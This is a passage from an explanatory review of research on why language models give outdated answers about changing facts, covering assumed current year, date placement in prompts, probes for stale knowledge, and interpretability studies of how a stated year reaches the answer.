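The four models are Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all without instruction tuning. After the plain question, each preferred the older name in 53–54% of the handovers. This is barely above chance, and the score averages over tokens, which favours long names with predictable endings. Depending on the model, 28–66% of the handovers passed the 5% threshold, and only 4.1–10.3% of those were conflicts. Heads of state had the highest rate in every model. So, at least in these small models, newer facts that a model has learned but does not use explain only a small part of the preference for older names.

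Putting a date in front of the question restored the preference for the newer name in 61–81% of the conflicts. This result is partly built in, because a handover counted as a conflict only if a dated question had already produced that preference.

### Telling the model today's date

In *When Facts Change*, adding the current date to the prompt, an obvious remedy when the default year is the problem, generally did not help. Phan and Nguyen, who tested much newer models on the 2025 merger of Vietnam's provinces, found that the position of the date matters a great deal.

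When the question gave no date, even Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which were among the best of the models that knew of the merger, gave the new province alone only about half the time. Phan and Nguyen then took 80 addresses without the province name and put today's date either in the question or in the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions to the model and is normally hidden from users.

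When Phan and Nguyen put the date in the system prompt and turned reasoning off, ten of twelve models still gave only the old province for 68–100% of the addresses. Moving the date into the question, as "as of" and the month, lowered that share for all eight models they tested both ways. It fell by 74 points for GPT-6, but one model's drop was within the margin of error. With reasoning on and the date in the system prompt, GPT-6 and Kimi K3 still gave only the old province for 70–78% of the addresses. Phan and Nguyen also offered six models a tool that returns the date, and with reasoning off, five never called it.

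A hidden date can also make a model look better informed than it is without one. Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B gave the new province for 55% of old addresses in its normal setup, where the surrounding software inserts today's date, and for 9% without that date.

A question with an old address names a district that no longer exists, so someone could take it as a question about the past. This ambiguity probably accounts for some of the results. When Phan and Nguyen used the wards' new names instead, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province first in 85–93% of cases. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the ward names that had also existed before the merger, so its default doesn't come from the wording of the address.

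### What year does a model assume it is?

A model might give old answers because it assumes the present is an earlier year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured the assumed year in two ways.

The first uses verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a model should predict "was", and after "In 2045 there", it should predict "will". For every year $y$ from 1950 to 2050, the researchers added up the probabilities of the past forms and of the present and future forms. The assumed current year is the first one in which the past forms lose:

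$$\min\{\,y : p_y(\text{was, were})<p_y(\text{is, are, will})\,\}$$

The second way is for the researchers to use ten prompts that get the model to name the current year, for example by starting a story set in that year, and average the answers.

In 13 base models (models without instruction tuning), the year inferred from verb tense was on average 0.85 years away from the training cutoff, compared with 2.71 years for an earlier method based on perplexity. For Llama 3.1 8B, verb tense gave 2022, while its training text ran to December 2023. The results were consistent when the prompt was reworded.

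The year a model names when asked comes from instruction tuning. Before tuning, the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave 2011 on average, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts. After tuning, it always gave 2023. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the tuning examples, the model named 2223, but the year implied by its verb tenses stayed at 2022.

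Stating the year in the system prompt has a similarly uneven effect. Van Adrichem and colleagues told a version of OLMo 2 "The current year is ..." for 351 years from 1900 to 2250. It named the stated year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tense matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters behaved the same way (100% and 1.1%). The 27-billion-parameter version matched the tense 53.3% of the time, so size or newer training may narrow the gap. Editing the weights could change either the year a model named or the year its verb tense implied, but no edit changed both.

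This may partly explain why a date in the system prompt helped so little with the Vietnamese addresses. A model can repeat the date correctly while its other predictions stay the same. However, the two studies used different models and tasks, and choosing a verb tense is not the same as choosing between facts. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried to infer the assumed year from what the models knew about events and current affairs, but neither attempt gave a clear year.

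### When the fact changed after the cutoff

A model cannot recall a change that happened after its training text ended, whatever the prompt. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* therefore separates answers that were still right at the cutoff from answers that were already outdated by then. Its test has 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, covering heads of government, head coaches, chairpersons and owners. Each question names a year from 2010 to 2026. The list of holders for each fact comes from a Wikidata snapshot of April 2026. The test uses only years in which one holder was in place all year.

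A fact counts as changed for a model if the holder at that model's cutoff differs from the holder in the snapshot. The paper defines five categories based on whether the fact changed and what the model answered. In its example, a team has coach A until 2020, B from 2020 to 2023, and C from 2023 onwards, and the question asks who coaches the team in 2026.

| Category | Changed since the cutoff? | The model names | In the example |
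|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | no | the right holder | C, with a 2024 cutoff |
| Anachronism | no | someone whose term ended before the cutoff | A or B, with a 2024 cutoff |
| Stale recall | yes | someone whose term ended before the cutoff | A, with a 2022 cutoff |
| Obsolete-current | yes | the holder at the cutoff | B, with a 2022 cutoff |
| Confabulation | yes | someone who is not on the list | D, with a 2022 cutoff |

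How to judge the answer B therefore depends on the model's training cutoff. A model with a 2024 cutoff could have learned about C but still named a former coach. For a model with a 2022 cutoff, B was the right coach when its training ended, and its training text could not show that C would take over. Answering A would be a worse error for the 2022 model, because it could have learned about B.

The researchers tested six instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and training cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. Llama 2 7B named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, which is stale recall because he had left the job before the model's cutoff. It also named Tom Wolf as the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, but he still held the office at the cutoff. In total, Llama 2 7B gave 190 answers that were already outdated at its cutoff and 165 that became outdated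 later. The totals for all six models were 454 and 396, so about half of the outdated answers were stale recall. This fits the finding that a larger Llama 2 model mostly gave answers from 2019.

Outdated names were still a minority of the wrong answers about changed facts, from 14% (Qwen2.5 7B) to 48% (Gemma 2 9B). The rest matched nobody on the list. Calling these "confabulation" is a little too strong, because an outdated answer may look invented if Wikidata lacks a holder or the name-matching program misses a nickname. The true share of outdated answers is therefore probably higher.

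The five categories also leave out the largest group of answers. Each model gave between 1,611 and 2,682 wrong answers that were about unchanged facts and did not count as anachronisms. Small models get most of these questions wrong whether or not the fact has changed since the cutoff.

### A probe for changed facts

The same researchers tested whether a model's hidden states indicate that its answer may be outdated. A hidden state is the list of numbers a network computes for each token at each layer. The researchers trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the first token of the answer. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers, and a high total predicts that the fact has changed since the cutoff. They trained the probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%.

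They report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen changed fact a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(\text{score}_{\text{changed}}>\text{score}_{\text{unchanged}})$$

On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, the probe scored 0.80–0.93, depending on the model. Methods that rely on the model's confidence, or on signs that its answer is correct, averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. These methods fail because a model can name a former coach as confidently as the current one. Flagging the 20% of answers with the highest entropy would still miss 55% of the stale-recall answers.

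#### Why the questions had to come after the cutoff

The first version of the test, which used questions from all years, was too easy. Changed facts mostly appear in questions about years after the cutoff, so a probe could do well using the year in the question alone. When the researchers used only questions about years after each model's cutoff, AUROC fell from 0.94–0.98 to the 0.80–0.93 given above, and the probe worked best at a different layer in five of the six models.

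Even so, it's strange that a model should carry information about something that had not happened when its training ended. The probe presumably picks up on things that make a change likely. How often a post has changed hands is an obvious candidate, so the researchers built a baseline that uses nothing else. If a post changed holders $\rho$ times a year before the cutoff $\tau$, the score for a question about year $t$ is

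$$s=1-e^{-\rho\,(t-\tau)}$$

A club that changed its coach every two years has $\rho=0.5$, so three years after the cutoff the score is $1-e^{-1.5}\approx 0.78$. This formula needs no access to the model and got an AUROC of 0.709, better than all the methods based on confidence or correctness. On the same questions, the probe got 0.905. On the 8% of questions about posts that had not changed before the cutoff, where the formula does no better than chance, the probe got 0.777. So the probe uses something beyond the rate of change, though the paper doesn't identify what. The probe did better on facts that often appear with a date in training text (0.945 for the top quarter) than on facts that rarely do (0.782 for the bottom quarter).

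The researchers also gave two models with different cutoffs the same questions about facts that had changed between those cutoffs. The probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score in 97.5–99.8% of cases, which suggests that the signal depends on the model and not only on the question. However, these comparisons may include facts the probes were trained on, because one comparison covers 985 questions, about half of all those dated after Llama 2's cutoff, while the test set held only a fifth of the facts.

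A signal like this could help decide which answers to look up. In a simulation that checked 20% of the answers against Wikidata, choosing them with the probe caught 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 49% for the rate-of-change formula and 45% for the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer.

No comparable detector exists yet for the other kind of outdated answer, where the model has learned the newer fact but still answers with the older one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* also trained a linear probe to recognise such conflicts, but its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66.

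## How does the stated year change the answer inside the network?

A probe can find information about time in a model's hidden states, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information to answer. To find out, researchers change something inside the network while it processes a dated question, then check whether the answer changes.

### Layers, attention heads and MLPs

The models in these experiments are stacks of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. The network keeps a hidden state for every token of the prompt, and each layer updates it in two steps. First, the attention heads (32 per layer in this model) move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the state at each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the state at the final position to compute the probability of each possible next token.

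What one attention head adds at position $i$ is a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones:

$$\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ measures how much position $i$ reads from position $j$, and $v_j$ is what the head passes on from the state at position $j$.

In the prompt "In 2019, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", the model predicts the club from the hidden state at "for", so the year has to affect that state. Attention heads can move information about the year there directly from "2019" or through the tokens in between. The state at "Ronaldo" can include this information only because the year comes earlier in the prompt.

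### Blocking attention and copying states

Attention blocking sets the attention weights between two groups of tokens to zero. If Juventus becomes less likely when attention from "for" to "2019" is blocked, that connection was contributing to the answer.

Activation patching uses two runs whose prompts differ only in the year. The researcher copies the hidden state at one position and layer of the 2019 run into the same place in the 2012 run, then runs the remaining layers. If the prediction moves from Real Madrid towards Juventus, the copied state contained something that depended on the year.

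To measure how far it moves, researchers take the margin $m$, which is the model's score for Juventus minus its score for Real Madrid before the softmax. The recovery is then

$$R=\frac{m_{\text{copied}}-m_{2012}}{m_{2019}-m_{2012}}$$

Suppose the margin is −2 in the 2012 run and +3 in the 2019 run. If copying one state raises the 2012 margin to 0, the recovery is 2/5 = 0.4. A recovery of 0 means the copy made no difference, and 1 means it had the same effect as changing the year in the prompt.

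### Attention heads specialised for dated facts

The group that built *ChroKnowledge* asked whether a model has particular heads for dated facts. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, treated the network as a graph whose connections run between heads, MLPs, input and output. They scored each connection $e$ by how much the log probability of the right answer falls without it:

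$$S(e)=\log p(o\mid s,r,t)-\log p_{\text{without }e}(o\mid s,r,t)$$

The researchers kept the connections that scored above 0.1, which left a small circuit for each fact. The dated facts came from 1999, 2004 and 2009 and included David Beckham's clubs, South Korea's presidents and the chief executives of Chrysler. For comparison, they built circuits for facts that never change, such as the colour inside a fruit.

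Park and colleagues found some heads in almost all the dated circuits and in none of the others, and named them temporal heads. Llama 2 7B had two, in layers 15 and 18. Qwen1.5 7B and Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, had one each. The heads also appeared, though less strongly, when the prompt contained "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens" instead of "In 2004", so they don't respond only to digits.

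To test these heads, the researchers set the heads' output to zero. They measured the probability of the right answer relative to the other candidates, such as a country's presidents from other years. They also ran the models on TriviaQA, a set of general quiz questions.

| Model | Heads removed | Dated facts | Unchanging facts | TriviaQA (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% | 55.4 → 54.9 |
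| Qwen1.5 7B | 1 | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% | 46.8 → 46.2 |

Only the probabilities for dated facts fell noticeably, which supports the idea that the heads specialise. But the size of the fall varies greatly between kinds of facts. Phi-3-mini's fall comes almost entirely from national defence budgets, where the probability dropped from 73.7% to 11.5%. Over the other six categories, its average fell only from 29.1% to 28.4%. About half of Llama 2's fall comes from 33 questions about the highest-grossing film of a given year.

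For athletes' teams, the category most like the Ronaldo example, the probability fell by 1.9 points in Llama 2 and 0.4 in Qwen1.5, and rose by 0.4 in Phi-3-mini. National leaders were the only category with a clear drop in all three models, of 2.5 to 7.8 points. The results don't include a comparison with removing randomly chosen heads, so it's hard to tell how unusual drops of this size are.

Park and colleagues then tried to correct a wrong answer through a single head. They took the head's output from prompts the model answered with the right year's fact and added it to a prompt it answered wrongly. Doing this with the layer-18 head in Llama 2 changed the model's answer for Russia's president in 2009 from Vladimir Putin to the correct Dmitry Medvedev. Of all the heads in Llama 2, this one corrected answers most often, which is better evidence for its role than the small drops in the table.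 The same method hardly worked in Phi-3-mini.

#### Not every model seems to have them

*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* repeated the search on three other models. It found candidate heads in layers 0, 2 and 7 of Gemma 2 2B, but none in Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.2 1B. These are small models, and larger ones may differ.

The same paper found that MLPs matter too. It replaced each MLP with a transcoder, a wider network that approximates the MLP with only a few units active at a time, which makes the units easier to interpret. In Gemma 2 2B, 31 units in layers 4 to 7 were active whichever year the prompt named. Inverting them lowered the F1 score on questions about 2020 from 0.91 to 0.38. Inverting 31 random units lowered it to 0.74, so about a third of the drop could come from disturbing any 31 units.

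Other units were tied to a particular period, including one in layer 7 that responds to text about the coronavirus pandemic. Amplifying such units had much less effect than stating the year. On questions about "recent" facts, amplification raised F1 for 2020 from 0.07 to 0.18, compared with 0.35 when the question gave the year.

### Two routes from the year to the answer

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* examines how the year gets from the start of the prompt to the answer, which temporal heads don't show because they are single components. It uses TempLAMA's questions in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and mostly compares pairs of prompts that differ only in the year.

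The researchers first blocked attention to the year in nine adjacent layers at a time. Blocking it from the subject's tokens made the right answer less likely, mostly in the early and middle layers. Blocking it from the final position had little effect in the earliest layers but made the right answer less likely from the middle layers onward. Blocking it from the relation's other words had little effect. This suggests that the year influences the answer by two routes, one through the subject's tokens and one directly to the final position.

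#### Through the subject

The researchers then copied the state at the subject's last token from one year's run into the other's. In all four models, this raised the score of the object for the copied year and lowered that of the object for the other year. The scores of the subject's remaining objects hardly changed. The state therefore makes Ronaldo's club for that year more likely, rather than all his clubs equally.

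The copied state might contain only a signal for "2019" that would work equally well for any subject. To check, the researchers averaged the change in the state between the same two years across other subjects, and added that average instead. Recovery was 0.24 to 0.38 with the true state, depending on the model, and −0.01 to 0.10 with the average change. So at least three quarters of the effect was specific to the subject.

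A general signal for a year can still be useful if it enters the network early enough. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025), in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, ran a short text such as "2022" through Llama 2, saved the hidden states, and added them to those at the start of a question with no year. Asked for the current prime minister of Japan, the 7-billion-parameter version changed its answer from Yoshihide Suga to Fumio Kishida, who held the office in 2022. The later layers presumably combined the added signal with the subject, as they do when the year is in the prompt.

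The final position still has to read the subject's state, and the relation determines which heads do this. Changing "played for" to "was attending" shifted the reading from some heads to others far more than changing the year did, in every layer of all four models. To find the heads most sensitive to the relation, the researchers scored each head $h$ by its attention weight from the final position to the subject's last token:

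$$\text{score}_h=\text{average of }\;\bigl|\alpha_h-\alpha_h^{\text{other relation}}\bigr|-\bigl|\alpha_h-\alpha_h^{\text{other year}}\bigr|$$

They took the top 10% of heads and removed only what these heads carried from the subject to the final position. They chose the heads on four fifths of the facts and tested them on the rest. The table shows how often the model's first token, which had been right, changed:

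| What the researchers removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Reads of the subject by relation-sensitive heads | 67% (DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama), 63% (Llama 3.1), 52% (Qwen2.5 and Ministral) |
| Reads of the subject by random heads with similar contributions | 8–12% |
| Reads of the subject by "time-sensitive" heads | 2–5% |

These heads matter for the answer, but this experiment alone doesn't show that they carry the year, because a model needs to read the subject to answer any question about it, dated or not. The copying experiment provides the evidence that the subject's state depends on the year.

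#### Directly from the year

To test the direct route, the researchers took the difference between what the final position reads from the year's tokens in the two runs and added it to the run for the other year. This recovered 37% to 49% of the margin. When they held the MLPs at the final position to their earlier outputs, at most 1% was left. Attention brings the year to the final position, but this barely affects the choice between Real Madrid and Juventus until the MLPs there have processed it. The preference for the right object appears in the upper layers.

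#### How the two routes combine

To compare the routes, the researchers blocked the year from every later token except the ones they chose. They measured how much the margin improved when only the subject could read the year ($G_S$), when only the final position could ($G_L$), and when both could ($G_{\text{both}}$). If the routes act independently, the gains should add up:

$$G_S+G_L=G_{\text{both}}$$

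The sum of the two routes' separate gains would be larger than the joint gain if either route could produce the full effect alone, and smaller if the year had to arrive by both routes to have any effect. In three models, the sum was within 5% of the joint gain, and in the DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama it was 7% below. Weakening the subject route also did not make the direct route stronger.

Together, the routes accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's contribution when nothing was blocked. The rest must pass through other tokens, such as the relation's words or the comma after the year.

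Of the queries that gained from at least one route, 73% to 82% gained from both. This count includes very small gains, and with stricter thresholds the share was 42% to 66%. The balance depended strongly on the relation. The subject route's share is $G_S/(G_S+G_L)$:

| Relation | Share of the subject route |
|---|---|
| position held | 64–75% |
| employer | about 50% |
| member of sports team | 20–46% |
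| owned by | 14–34% (three models) |

So for a fact about Ronaldo's club, the direct route usually contributes more. Different models also tended to rely on the same route for the same fact, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.82 between pairs of models. The balance between routes therefore seems to depend more on the facts than on the particular model, but the paper doesn't establish why positions and sports teams differ.

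### Do the two accounts conflict?

Park and colleagues found that removing one or two temporal heads makes a model worse at recalling facts tied to a particular year. In the later study, removing the reads of many "time-sensitive" heads changed only 2% to 5% of answers. The two groups chose different heads and removed different things, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

The later study chose heads whose attention to the subject changes more with the year than with the relation, and removed only what these heads carried from the subject to the final position. Temporal heads are those that appeared in the dated circuits, and Park and colleagues silenced them completely. These heads attend strongly to the year and the subject that follows it. A head that carries the year into the subject's state could be essential to the subject route, but the later experiment would not remove that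 contribution.

The formula for a head's output shows why "time-sensitive" heads might matter so little. Replacing 2012 with 2019 can change $v_j$, the information a head passes on from "Ronaldo", without changing the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$. If the year works mainly by changing the subject's state, choosing heads by how much their attention weights change would miss most of the heads that pass on that change.

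The two papers agree in some respects. Park and colleagues also restored states one layer at a time in Llama 2, and when the prompt included a year, the largest gains came from the subject's tokens. They concluded that the year merges mainly into the subject. The drop for national leaders, with almost none for athletes' teams, also resembles the later finding that positions depend more on the subject route. That resemblance is only suggestive, because the subject is a country in the leader questions but a person in TempLAMA's "position held". A direct test would be to silence a model's temporal heads and check whether the subject's state still depends on the year, but neither paper does this.

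### Does the year always reach the subject?

Other experiments raise more serious doubts about the subject route. *PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used 500 dated facts that the chat version of Llama 3 8B answers correctly. It added random noise to some of the tokens in a prompt, which spoiled the answer, and then restored one clean state at a time.

When noise was added to the subject, restoring the MLP output at the subject's last token in layer 4 raised the probability of the right answer by 0.55. When noise was added to the date, restoring the early MLP outputs at that token hardly helped, but restoring attention at the final position in layer 10 raised the probability by 0.36. In layers 4 to 8, the subject's states for an earlier and a later date were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 (1 means they point in the same direction). Huang and colleagues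 concluded that the model looks up the subject without regard to time, and that the date acts later.

This is close to the direct route without the subject route. Part of the disagreement may be about layers, because copying the subject's state has its largest effect in the middle of the network, after layer 8. A cosine similarity of 0.97 also leaves room for a difference that matters. Two states of length 1 with this similarity are still

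$$\sqrt{2-2\times 0.97}\approx 0.24$$

apart, or about a quarter of their length.

The studies' results also differ on which layers the final position needs to read the date in. Huang and colleagues blocked the final position from reading the date in a model whose facts they had edited. Blocking layers 2 to 8 cut the share of facts for which the model got both the old and the new answer right from 74% to 23%, while blocking later layers made almost no difference. The TempLAMA experiments showed nearly the reverse. But the edited facts were invented, such as an architect who becomes a journalist in 2027, and a model may not handle them like facts from its training text.

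The prompt format could explain more of the disagreement. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* copied states in six chat models, using 33 to 133 prompt pairs per model. Copying the state at the subject gave a recovery of 1.06 in Llama 2 and 0.94 in Mistral, but no more than about 0.01 in Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and two Gemma 2 models. Copying the state at the last token gave a recovery of at least 0.84 in all six, but this result is not very informative because it comes from the final layer, where the state already contains the answer.

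The paper attributes the difference to the chat format. In the four models with almost no recovery at the subject, a few tokens marking the start of the reply separate the question from the answer. Llama 2 and Mistral have no such tokens. But the six models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't confirm the explanation. The explanation is consistent with the TempLAMA experiments, which used plain sentences without a chat format and found the subject route in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. If it's right, the subject route may matter less when people use these models as chatbots.

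### Why this doesn't explain wrong answers

The evidence for the two routes comes only from English prompts that put the year first. In "Cristiano Ronaldo in 2019 played for", the subject's tokens come before the year, so information from the year can't reach them and the model couldn't use the subject route. The researchers did not test this order because such sentences are unusual in English, and the model might react to the odd wording. They suggest using a language in which both orders are natural. They also did not test months, full dates or references to events, nor larger models, because the experiments take about 150 times as much computing as ordinary prediction.

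Models may use different mechanisms to answer questions that state no year. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a model chooses verb tense through a mechanism like factual recall, but they found no consistent mechanism for how it names the current year.

The more basic limit is that the TempLAMA experiments include only changing facts that the model already gets right. These are probably the better-known facts, and the experiments show how the year selects between answers that the model has learned. If a model names Real Madrid for 2019, at least three things could have gone wrong:

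- It never learned that Ronaldo played for Juventus.
- It learned this, but the year's signal was too weak by the time it reached the final position.
- The signal arrived, but the upper MLPs still favoured Real Madrid, perhaps because the training text mentions it more often.

Copying states between two prompts that the model answers correctly doesn't distinguish these possibilities. One could instead copy the subject's state from a 2019 prompt that the model answers correctly into a differently worded one that it gets wrong. If the answer changed to Juventus, the model would have the fact, and the error would come from how it carries the year to the subject in the second prompt.

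*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* compares two kinds of wrong answer, outdated names and names that match no recorded holder, by measuring how much each MLP layer contributed to the name the model gave. The pattern across layers was nearly the same for both, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.997, even though a linear probe on the hidden states could distinguish them with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. But all of these facts had changed after the model's training cutoff, so the result doesn't explain why a model gives a wrong answer for a year that its training text covered.
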